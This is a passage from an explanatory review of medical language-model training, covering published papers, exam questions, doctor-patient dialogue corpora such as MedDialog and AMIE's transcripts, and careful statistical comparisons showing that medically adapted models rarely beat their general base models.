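| Papers, with better ones repeated | 61.6 | 52.4 |
| Papers and general text | 63.2 | 53.8 |
| Papers, general text and 10 billion tokens of computer code | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| Papers, general text, abstracts and guidelines | 74.4 | 53.8 |

Adding a little general text helped. Favoring better papers, which included dropping animal studies, preprints and retracted papers, made little difference. The last mixture added guidelines and 16 million abstracts. Hernández Cano and colleagues chose it because it had the highest overall average, but its whole advantage came from PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed abstracts. On the other three tests, the abstracts and guidelines did not improve the average score. Because the mixture added both at once, the experiment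 cannot isolate the effect of guidelines.

The team then trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron on 128 graphics processors, at a speed that implies the whole corpus took about two weeks. With five worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 63.3% on the medical tests, compared with 60.8% for Llama 2, and PubMedQA again accounted for more than half of the gain. After fine-tuning on each test's training questions, Meditron averaged 69.0% and Llama 2 averaged 67.2%. The team advised against using Meditron in medicine without further testing, including randomized trials.

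In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) later examined what the model had retained. They gave it the beginnings of documents and looked for runs of 30 tokens that it reproduced word for word. For guidelines, the rate was 10.5% in the smaller Meditron and 1.2% in Llama 2, while for full papers it was below 0.3% in both. Li and colleagues also read 400 longer passages that Meditron had reproduced from the guidelines, and 192 of them were the same WikiDoc disclaimer rather than the recommendations a developer would hope the model recalled exactly.

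### Open recipes of 2026

Meditron's successor does not use continued pretraining. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing chat models on eight public sets of medical questions and on new questions and answers that gpt-oss-120b generated, some of them from the guidelines. Machine-generated text makes up about 64% of the corpus. The team removed training text that overlapped with the test questions, and released the data and code. The original training data for five of the models are also public, so outsiders can inspect everything those models were trained on.

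All five models improved, by between 0.7 and 12.8 points on average. A model with 8 billion parameters improved the most, and its PubMedQA score doubled from 37.6% to 75.6%. So large a gain on yes/no/maybe questions suggests that it mostly learned the expected answer format. The strongest fully open model, Apertus-70B, rose from 47.2% to 53.8%. Google's MedGemma, whose training text is not public, scored 60.7% with fewer than half as many parameters.

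The team also retrained Apertus-70B without each part of the corpus in turn. Leaving out the guideline questions raised its average score slightly, to 54.3%, and barely changed how often a judging model preferred its free-text answers to the base model's (78.7% instead of 79.6%). This is some evidence against the view that guidelines are the most valuable text. The quality of the documents may be part of the reason. Physicians advising the team wanted to exclude WikiDoc as weak evidence, but the paper gives the same total of 46,469 guidelines as the 2023 corpus, which suggests that WikiDoc may have been kept. Its 33,058 documents would make up 71% of that total.

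*MedLLM* (2026) presents a model with under a billion parameters whose medical training text comes from the general web. The paper argues that PubMed is mostly written like abstracts and contains too little of the explanatory style that people want in answers. Software searched 46 million web documents for passages resembling the questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The passages found for each set were almost entirely different, so what counts as medical text in such a corpus depends heavily on the examples used to define it. The method could also favor pages that contain the exam questions themselves.

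*GuideSkill* uses software to convert guidelines into step-by-step diagnostic procedures for a model to run, rather than training the model on the guidelines. These procedures are easier to update than the model's weights.

### Exam questions as training text

Exam questions are published text too, and developers have relied on them heavily for fine-tuning. Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 707,000 examples, including 180,462 questions from MedMCQA and 11,290 from MedQA. They tested Med42 on the same two exams, among others, and described the results as zero-shot because the prompts contained no worked examples. Med42 scored 61.5% on MedQA and 72% on practice material for the US licensing exam.

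Christophe and colleagues did check for copied questions. Their software flagged 280 of 11,904 test questions as similar to something in the training data, and removing them lowered the MedQA score only to 61.0%. But practice questions can help a model even if none of them reappear in the test, because questions from one exam share a format, common topics and phrasing. In one flagged pair, both questions are about a head-injury patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The two patients have different symptoms, but the answer to both questions is 10.

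In Hernández Cano and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on exam questions raised Llama 2's MedQA score more than continued pretraining did. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% with worked examples in the prompt. Continued pretraining on Meditron's 48 billion tokens raised that to 52.0%, while fine-tuning on about 10,000 MedQA training questions, with no continued pretraining, raised it to 59.2%. Med42 scored 59.1% in the same tests, no better than the general model fine-tuned for the exam. *M-QALM* (2024) found that fine-tuning on such questions also hides differences between models, reducing the standard deviation of their accuracies from 9.0 points to 1.7.

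Li and colleagues found more direct traces of the training questions by deleting an answer option and asking models to supply it. PMC-LLaMA, whose training data also included exam questions, reproduced the missing option exactly for 17% of MedQA questions, compared with 5% for a smaller Llama 2 chat model. The general model gpt-oss-20b did so for 14% before any medical fine-tuning, which suggests that newer general models may have been trained on the questions as well.

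*Med42-v2* (2024) lists the same numbers of MedMCQA and MedQA questions in its training data. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) left both generations of Med42 out of the exam comparisons in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* because their training data included these questions.

Exam questions can still teach a model something useful. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed the eight public question sets from their corpus, MedQA accuracy fell by 3.5 points, while accuracy on MedXpertQA, a harder exam that was not in the training data, stayed at about 17%, as one would expect if the sets had served as exam practice. But the score on HealthBench, which grades free-text answers against physician-written criteria, also fell, from 51.9 to 40.2. Some of the eight sets contain questions asked by members of the public, which may account for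 part of that drop.

### What published text cannot teach

Papers do not show a model how clinicians write notes, but training on notes may make a model worse at processing papers. Gu and colleagues tested ClinicalBERT, which began as a version of BioBERT and was then trained on MIMIC notes, on finding relations between chemicals and proteins in abstracts. It scored 72.0, close to plain BERT's 71.9 and well below BioBERT's 76.1, so training on notes had apparently undone most of the benefit of training on papers.

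Published text also does not show what usual care looks like. Guidelines set out what doctors should do, trials report results for closely followed patients who met the entry criteria, and case reports tend to describe unusual cases. Guidelines also differ between countries, and Meditron's corpus mixed advice for Ontario with advice for Red Cross hospitals in war zones. Next-token training does not teach a model which advice applies to a particular patient. Advice also changes over time, and the papers in Meditron's corpus stop in August 2023.

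Much of medicine, including most local practice, is never published in journals. A researcher might study patients who skip tablets to save money, as the woman on apixaban does, but they would appear in the paper as a percentage.

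## The case for training on conversations between doctors and patients

The argument for dialogue is that notes and papers contain a doctor's conclusions but not the questions that led to them. The note on the woman taking apixaban reads "tol well" and leaves out the skipped tablets, which she mentioned in the consultation because the doctor asked an open question. A developer who wants a model to question patients, understand their answers or explain a treatment needs examples of people doing these things.

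*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common estimate that in some settings doctors make 60–80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone. Clinical notes keep little of that history in the patient's own words. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) compared 45 recorded therapy sessions at a rehabilitation hospital with the therapists' notes, which kept about one word for every thirteen spoken.

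Some of the lost words are small talk, but others show how patients describe symptoms and how sure they are. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each speaker's turns in a private collection of real outpatient visits in Telugu, a language of southern India. Patients sounded certain in only 32% of their answers, went beyond the question in 59%, and used medical terms in 13% of their turns. Training on notes gives a model only the doctor's rewording of such answers.

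### Four kinds of dialogue

Lists of medical dialogue data tend to lump together four kinds of text. The largest collections come from consultation websites, where a patient types a question and a doctor types a reply. *MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues) gathered English exchanges from two such sites, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, and Chinese ones from haodf.com. The published version (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tripled the Chinese part. Two smaller sets, HealthCareMagic-100k and iCliniq-10k, come from the same English sites, so they may well overlap with MedDialog.

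In acted consultations, clinicians interview people who play patients. *PriMock57* (2022) describes 57 consultations recorded by Babylon Health, a British telemedicine company, with seven clinicians. Each actor had a card giving the patient's background and symptoms. According to *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), most of the actors were between 25 and 45, so the set can include few patients like an 81-year-old on a blood thinner. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a larger American set of role-played visits, each with a matching note. This set is mainly for testing software that writes notes, and only 67 of its 207 visits are for training.

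Companies hold most of the third kind, recordings of real consultations. Some of them make ambient scribes, which transcribe each visit to draft the note. Shailya and colleagues name Abridge, Microsoft's Dragon Copilot and Suki as scribes in growing use in the United States, and Eka Care and Augnito as companies deploying them in India. Scribe makers are well placed to collect far more real speech than any public corpus contains, but their right to keep it and train on it is contested, and patients have sued over recordings. Other businesses hold recordings too. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) used 800 transcripts belonging to Babylon Health, and Google licensed nearly 99,000 for AMIE, its experimental diagnostic chatbot.

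Finally, language models can write dialogues, usually with one copy playing the doctor and another the patient. NoteChat and MedSynth are public examples. Some developers start from real speech. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 256 recorded cardiology interviews from a Chinese hospital to generate thousands of synthetic ones.

| Kind | Corpus | Language | Conversations | Typical length | Origin |
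|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | MedDialog, English part | English | 257,454 | 2 turns | iCliniq, HealthCareMagic |
| Website | MedDialog, Chinese part | Chinese | 3.4 million | about 3 turns | haodf.com |
| Website | HealthCareMagic-100k | English | about 100,000 | 2 turns | HealthCareMagic |
| Website | iCliniq-10k | English | about 10,000 | 2 turns | iCliniq |
| Acted | PriMock57 | English | 57 | about 9 minutes | Babylon Health, UK |
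| Acted | ACI-Bench | English | 207 | about 1,230 tokens | Role-play by experts, US |
| Recorded | Babylon Health transcripts | English | 800 | about 10 minutes | UK primary care |
| Recorded | Transcripts licensed for AMIE | English | 98,919 | 150 turns | US clinics, over ten years |
| Model-written | AMIE's simulated dialogues | English | 11,686 per training round | 21 turns | AMIE in every role |
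| Model-written | Cardiology dialogues | Chinese | 9,714 | 44 turns | Expanded from 256 recordings |

Real visits also vary much more in length than simulated ones. The middle half of AMIE's real transcripts ran from 75 to 196 turns, compared with 19 to 25 for its simulated dialogues. In the cardiology set, the standard deviation in length was about half a turn.

### What website exchanges teach

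In the English part of MedDialog, each conversation consists of one message from a patient and one reply from a doctor. Patients have to put their whole history into their only message, so a model trained on these exchanges learns to answer complete questions but doesn't learn to ask for missing information.

He and colleagues print a sample exchange that shows the problem. A woman of 39 has had pain in the left side of her chest for four days and cannot see a doctor because of a lockdown. The reply opens with a question about acid reflux and, before she can answer, recommends a muscle relaxant, vitamin B12, more iron in her diet and at least 30 to 40 minutes of cardio exercise. Her last ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, was six months old, but the reply mentions an ECG only in an unexplained fragment near the end. Nobody examined her, and the exchange does not show what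 was wrong.

Chinese exchanges have more back-and-forth, but the doctor still doesn't examine the patient. In the Chinese sample, a parent asks about a baby's red eye, and the doctor works from a photograph after saying it is unclear. The doctor first suggests blepharitis (inflamed eyelids), then blepharitis or a stye, and finally records a stye. In the paper's English translation, both Chinese terms appear as "blepharitis".

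ChatDoctor was the best-known early chatbot to learn from conversations between doctors and patients. In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) chose real exchanges because patients describe symptoms casually, and they expected machine-written questions to be too specific. They collected about 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic, used software to remove very short ones, removed erroneous answers by hand, and deleted identifying details. They also ran a grammar checker over the text, which must have removed some of the casual language they wanted. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B first on 52,000 general instructions and then on the medical exchanges, which took three hours on six graphics processors.

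ChatDoctor's developers tested it on questions from iCliniq, treating the site's own replies as correct. They used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and the ChatGPT of the time scored 0.8406. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it may reflect style, since ChatDoctor had learned from replies on a similar website. Similarity to iCliniq's replies is also an unreliable measure of accuracy. For example, an iCliniq doctor told a patient who had a one-sided headache and feared a brain tumor that a "brain tumor headache will be on both sides", which is not a reliable rule. ChatDoctor's more impressive answers, about mpox and a newly approved drug, came from looking the terms up in outside sources, so they are not evidence for dialogue training.

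### Testing what dialogue adds

Medical schools test communication directly. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations and interview actors while examiners mark each student against a checklist. In *LLM-Empowered Medical Patient Communication*, Shao, Seraj and colleagues (2025) drew on the OSCE and other teaching frameworks to list 12 situations that clinicians must handle, such as taking a history, obtaining informed consent, breaking bad news and referring a patient onward. They then checked which of these appeared in 22 public datasets.

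Exam questions and similar knowledge sets covered two to six situations. Most conversation sets covered more: six for HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, eight for MedDialog and nine for the broadest Chinese collections. Even the broadest lacked worked-through examples of informed consent, counseling before a procedure or handing a patient over to another team. A situation counted only if a dataset showed it explicitly, so one-way advice on a subject did not qualify.

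The same team ran an unusually direct test of what conversations add. They fine-tuned two small chat models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on four knowledge sets, four conversation sets or a mixture, taking 10,000 examples from each set and keeping the training settings the same. The conversation sets were HealthCareMagic-100k, iCliniq-10k, MedDialog and NoteChat. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

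| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on medical questions (%) | Similarity to reference replies (BERTScore × 100) | HealthBench | MedCommEval | Reading-level gap (school grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 52.6 | 82.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.84 |
| Knowledge sets | 54.8 | 82.8 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.76 |
| Conversation sets | 52.4 | 86.1 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 2.16 |
| Equal mixture | 54.8 | 86.4 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 2.48 |

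The reading-level gap is how much harder the reply is to read than the patient's question. Training on conversations narrowed this gap by about two-thirds of a school grade and made replies more like those in the reference dialogues, but it did not improve medical accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, except that its HealthBench score did not change.

Shao and colleagues measured communication with their own test, MedCommEval. Two trained raters scored each reply for qualities including empathy, clear explanation, questioning and shared decisions, without knowing which model had written it. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered the scores, and conversations lowered them more than knowledge sets did. Among single datasets, iCliniq lowered LLaMA3-8B's score the most, from 0.47 to 0.38. Of the three mixtures tested, the equal mixture scored worst on MedCommEval. Shao and colleagues conclude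 that it gives the best balance, but their combined score leaves out MedCommEval.

A likely explanation is that these chat models already wrote more courteous replies than the doctors on the websites. If so, imitating the doctors made the models' replies plainer but less attentive. The experiment is a better test of website text than of conversation in general, since three of the four sets came from consultation sites and the raters judged single replies, which don't show whether a model can interview a patient.

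Another limit of existing dialogue sets, including MedDialog and HealthCareMagic-100k, is that they mainly cover the stage before diagnosis, when a patient describes a problem and asks what to do. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified this limit in *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks*. They worked with doctors to define 22 tasks across four stages of care (before diagnosis, diagnosis, treatment and afterward) and built DoctorFLAN, a set of about 92,000 Chinese questions and answers covering all four.

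On DoctorFLAN's test questions, DISC-MedLLM, a model trained to act as a virtual doctor, scored 4.24 on average, compared with 6.57 for its general counterpart, Baichuan-13B-Chat. It trailed by only 0.64 before diagnosis, but by 2.28 in diagnosis and 2.77 in treatment. This pattern would be expected if the dialogues taught little about the later stages. But DoctorFLAN tests help for doctors, and DISC-MedLLM was trained to advise patients, so part of the gap may come from testing it on a task it wasn't trained for.

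The team also fine-tuned another general model, Baichuan2-7B, on DoctorFLAN to produce DotaGPT. DotaGPT scored 8.25 on the same test, compared with 6.59 for Baichuan2-7B's ordinary chat version. The training and test questions came from the same project, which favors DotaGPT. On a separate set of longer conversations, human raters gave DotaGPT 8.54 and the chat version 8.25, a smaller difference. GPT-4 polished DoctorFLAN's answers using reference material and doctors checked them, so they are not recorded speech either.

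### AMIE

To train Google's AMIE, Tu and colleagues used transcripts of real visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians in 51 specialties. They kept only exchanges between doctors and patients, removed markers for laughter and inaudible speech, and set aside a tenth of the conversations for validation. The training mixture also included exam questions, long answers written by experts and summaries of hospital notes.

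An earlier paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), describes the fine-tuning. The base model, Google's general model PaLM 2, learned to produce the next turn as either doctor or patient, given everything said before. The team picked about three turns per speaker from each dialogue as targets, or roughly 4% of the turns in an average real transcript and 28% in an average simulated one.

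The researchers added simulated dialogues because the real ones missed many diseases and were full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and unexplained references. This is awkward for the case for conversation, since such features are part of how patients talk. The simulation worked as follows:

1. Software searched the web for a disease's symptoms, treatment and typical patients, and AMIE wrote invented cases from the results.
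2. AMIE played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over.
3. AMIE also played a critic who knew the diagnosis and commented on the doctor's questions, empathy and accuracy. The doctor then started again with the same patient, and this happened twice.
4. The team discarded dialogues in which the doctor missed the diagnosis and used the rest in the next round of fine-tuning.

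Each round produced four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones.

To test AMIE, the team ran a remote version of an OSCE with 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. Trained actors consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in random order, without being told which was which. Specialists then judged the conversations and proposed diagnoses. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The format suited AMIE because doctors rarely interview patients by live chat. AMIE's longer replies may also have seemed more caring. In simulations, it had more trouble diagnosing patients with poor English.

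The team also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. These were about as good as the diagnoses it made from its own conversations, and better than the doctors'. AMIE was therefore better than the doctors at interpreting information from patients, but no better at getting it. The dialogue training may have helped AMIE match the doctors at questioning. But the main test compared AMIE with doctors, not with a version of PaLM 2 trained without the dialogues, so it cannot show how much the dialogues helped.

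*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has since tested AMIE by text chat with real patients who had urgent concerns at an academic primary care clinic. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it could not see the patients' records. Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication that October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety, but corrected or supplemented up to six chats. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients fared better because of AMIE. According to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*,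 a nationwide randomized study is under way.

Text chat also leaves out much of a consultation. Palepu (2026) describes a version for video calls, tested so far in simulated consultations, that can respond to a cough, a patient's gait or visible discomfort. It runs on Gemini instead of PaLM 2, which makes it even harder to judge how much the original transcripts contributed.

### Why real recordings remain scarce

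Outsiders cannot easily repeat AMIE's training, because Google licensed the transcripts from a private organization. Shailya and colleagues report that few recordings of real consultations in English are public, and that most available English sets are acted or machine-written. The largest public collections are Chinese and contain typed exchanges rather than recorded visits. For Indian languages, the researchers knew of no public corpus of real multi-turn consultations.

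One explanation for the shortage of public doctor-patient conversations is that they are sensitive. Removing identifying details is difficult and expensive, and often impractical for a large collection. *PriMock57* gives the same reason for using actors and adds that audio is especially hard to de-identify. In 2023, Yim and colleagues offered a second explanation, that clinics did not routinely record visits. This is changing as more clinics adopt ambient scribes, but the new recordings are no easier to share.

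The shortage affects research as well as training. Shailya and colleagues wanted to compare Indian and American consultations but found no open set of real American ones, so they used ACI-Bench and another scripted set. They therefore could not measure how far acted American visits differ from real ones. In the Indian data, doctors interrupted in 23% of turns in real visits and 12% in acted ones. The real visits were in Telugu and the acted ones in Hindi, so language or setting may account for some of the difference.

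## The case for using general models without medical training

Training a model on medical text costs money, and hospitals and companies keep much of the most useful text private. Some researchers think hospitals can skip this training. Developers already train general models on much of the published medical literature, and a new general model often outperforms an older one adapted to medicine. Training can't give any model a patient's latest potassium result or last week's change to the hospital's antibiotic policy, but software can put both in the prompt.

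Jeong and colleagues, who ran the most careful test of this view, note that nearly all the adapted models they examined were further trained mainly on PubMed text. Since general corpora such as the Pile already include PubMed papers, this continued pretraining may repeat text the base model was already trained on.

Anyone adapting a model also faces the problem that general models improve quickly. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two adapted models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models in relative terms. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score.

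General models have also improved on real notes. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 general models could identify 29 conditions in 380 notes from two US institutions. Its main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.3%, even after excluding the 31% of questions for which it gave no usable answer. Llama 3 of the same size scored 70.8%. Progress then slowed, with Llama 3.3 reaching 72.5% and the largest Qwen 2.5 text model doing worse than its predecessor. The study included no adapted models, and none of its general models is current.

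### Comparing a model with its own base

A new general model may beat an older medical one because it is larger or better built. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that such a result cannot show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. Testing an adapted model against the model its developers started from avoids this problem.

Jeong and colleagues did this for ten adapted language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Meditron, BioMistral and Med42. The models came from seven projects, only four of which had compared their model with its base, and none had checked whether the differences could be due to chance. The new tests used 22 sets of text questions, 8 of them drawn from clinical notes.

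Each model got its own prompt. For every set of questions, the researchers sampled ten prompt formats, added a default one, and sampled ten groups of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on held-back questions and kept the best. (In tests without examples, they varied only the format. Where developers had recommended a format, they kept it.)

The choice of prompt format changed the results. On one set of questions, the adapted model Clinical Camel did best when the word "Question" was placed between asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while its base model, Llama 2, did best with hash marks and a colon. When both models used the prompts chosen for Clinical Camel, it significantly beat Llama 2 on 54.5% of the knowledge question sets and lost on none. When each model used prompts chosen for it, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on 36.4%.

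### How large a difference has to be

Suppose an adapted model answers 72% of 200 questions correctly and its base answers 70%. If the two results came from independent samples of questions, the 95% interval around the difference would be:

±1.96 · √(0.72 · 0.28/200 + 0.70 · 0.30/200) = ±0.089

The adapted model's true advantage could then be anywhere from −7 to +11 percentage points, so the test provides almost no evidence of which model is better.

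But both models answered the same 200 questions, and many questions are easy or hard for both. Say both are right on 132 and both are wrong on 48. They differ on only 20, with the adapted model alone right on 12 and the base alone right on 8. With b = 12, c = 8 and n = 200, the paired interval is:

±1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = ±0.044

Pairing halves the margin of error, because the 180 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. The interval still runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points, so this does not establish that the adapted model is better. If the models kept disagreeing on a tenth of the questions, it would take nearly 1,000 questions for a 2-point lead to be statistically significant. The MedQA test has 1,273 questions, but EHRNoteQA, one of the note-based tests in this study, had 105.

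McNemar's test uses the same 20 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) applied this test to general and specialized models answering questions about biomedical articles. Most of the gaps, including some that looked large, were not statistically significant.

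Jeong and colleagues compared the models using a bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original, and then calculated the difference in accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The adapted model won or lost only if that range excluded zero, and otherwise the result was a tie. On knowledge questions asked without worked examples, the adapted models won 9.0% of comparisons. That figure would have been 74.2% if the researchers had chosen prompts only for the adapted models and compared raw scores.

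However, a tie on 105 questions does not prove that two models are equally good, because a real improvement of several points could easily still result in a tie.

### What the ten comparisons found

An earlier version of the study, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covered seven adapted language models. With three worked examples in the prompt, they won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The 2025 revision added questions from clinical notes and tests after fine-tuning. In this table, each comparison is one adapted model against its base on one set of questions:

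| Questions | How the models were used | Comparisons | Adapted model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
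| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes comes from only three sets of questions. Five others were excluded because their notes were too long to fit in the prompt alongside worked examples. In two of the three, the model has to say what an abbreviation stands for, and in the third it has to judge whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note. None requires the model to process a whole note.

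Some of the losses also occurred because models didn't answer in the required form. When the researchers restricted the models to the answer letters, losses on the same note questions fell to 43.3% and wins rose to 33.3%. On knowledge questions with three examples, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, but wins stayed at about 11%. Adaptation apparently damaged some models' ability to follow instructions without adding much medical knowledge.

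On clinical notes, Clinical Camel won 87.5% of its comparisons and the first Med42 won 75% when the prompt included no examples. Both began as a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and both were trained partly on text in the form of conversations. Their advantage may therefore have come from learning to answer questions at all. When the prompt included three examples, Clinical Camel won none of its three comparisons, though Med42 still won two.

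The best evidence for medical pretraining comes from fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same training questions, the adapted models gained an average of 1.6 percentage points on knowledge questions and never did significantly worse. They showed no consistent gain on questions about clinical notes, where 68 of the 75 comparisons were ties. Both kinds of model did well on these questions after fine-tuning, which suggests that a hospital with labeled examples can start from a general model.

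These tests used only questions with fixed answers, so they do not cover summaries or advice. The researchers also fine-tuned small add-ons instead of all the weights, and full fine-tuning might have given a different result.

### Clinical tasks and unfamiliar cases

Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025), in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, compared 12 adapted models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the adapted models did worse. Dada and colleagues point out that earlier favorable results came mostly from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect clinical work.

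*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) had already raised this doubt. It tested models on clinical tasks and on two series of case vignettes, which served as unseen material. Adapted models did well on familiar exams, but their results on the new material varied from task to task. The researchers recommended exploring retrieval instead of more training. Dorfner, Dada and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models*. Dada and another researcher worked on both projects, so the projects are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

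All three studies tested models that are now old, and developers had adapted most of those models using papers rather than hospital notes. The results are good evidence against further training on published text, but much weaker evidence about models trained on hospital notes, such as Lang1.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test, also found that adapted models scored below general ones. It gave 52 models 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2 out of 100, compared with 29.0 for its general counterpart. Several adapted models improved sharply when the prompt included five worked examples. Meditron-70B rose from 15.7 to 32.1, which again suggests that it had trouble following instructions. General models were still far from mastering these tasks, and the highest score was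 55.5.

### Newer models on real records

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models on real discharge summaries from 967 patients in MIMIC-IV, with one to five summaries per patient. The models answered a series of multiple-choice questions about each patient, such as what had caused an admission and whether the same problem led to the next one. After each answer, they had to pick out the sections of the record that supported it.

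| Model | Answers correct | Sources correct | Patients with every answer and source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.9% | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 88.1% | 70.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 62.1% | 49.5% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.4's lead over MedGemma matters to a hospital choosing a model, but it does not isolate the effect of medical training. Comparing Gemma with MedGemma comes closer, since both began as the same pretrained model. MedGemma gave fewer correct answers at both sizes, although the smaller version was slightly better at finding sources. The larger MedGemma was the one Google trained partly on health records, so its result also weakens the case for training on clinical notes. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had its own training in following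 instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the test's questions, which may have raised its successor's scores. Medical experts checked all the questions, but only one reviewed each patient's set. Even the best models got at least one answer or source wrong for about half the patients, so high scores on individual questions can hide errors a clinician would see in ordinary use.

General models also did well on health records in Finnish, a language with little medical training text. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested locally run models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 95.3% correctly, and a Qwen3 model less than half its size reached 95.1%. Gemma 27B scored 92.7%, compared with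 92.1% for its medically trained version, MedGemma 27B. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 74.5% and Gemma 72.6%. Models adapted to Finnish had no systematic advantage either.

The best model gave answers with clinically significant errors 2.9% of the time. In some cases, one wording of a question produced a correct answer and another produced a significant error. This is a safety problem for both general and adapted models.

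On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which includes questions spanning several hospital admissions, MedGemma 27B had the highest overall score among the specialized models, largely because it declined to answer unanswerable questions. It remained weak at combining facts from different admissions.

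Some recent results favor medical training. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) compared Gemma and MedGemma on filling in 132 items from each of 857 Italian notes. MedGemma's macro-F1 score was higher when the models handled items one at a time (0.670 against 0.602) or in groups (0.702 against 0.672), and slightly lower when they handled all 132 at once. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, also found MedGemma ahead of Gemma at both sizes, mostly on question-answering tests, but general models held the top places on their leaderboards. These results count against the claim that adaptation never helps, but not against the argument for using a stronger general model.

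### Supplying facts when the model is used

Retrieval is the main alternative to training for facts that are local or change often. The software often chooses passages for the prompt by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, doing the same with the user's question, and picking the closest matches. For the 81-year-old woman on apixaban, retrieval could supply the current dosing rule and her latest weight and creatinine. If the rule changes, the hospital replaces one document. The doctor can also open the passage and check it.

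*ClinicalBench* (2026) measured the effect of retrieval on accuracy, using 400 questions about MIMIC-IV records. Retrieval raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy from 25.2% to 56.2%, and that of a newer 4-billion-parameter version from 33.0% to 50.7%. So adapted models need retrieval as well, and even with it they gave many wrong answers. The exact scores are uncertain because software graded the answers by keyword and some labels were faulty.

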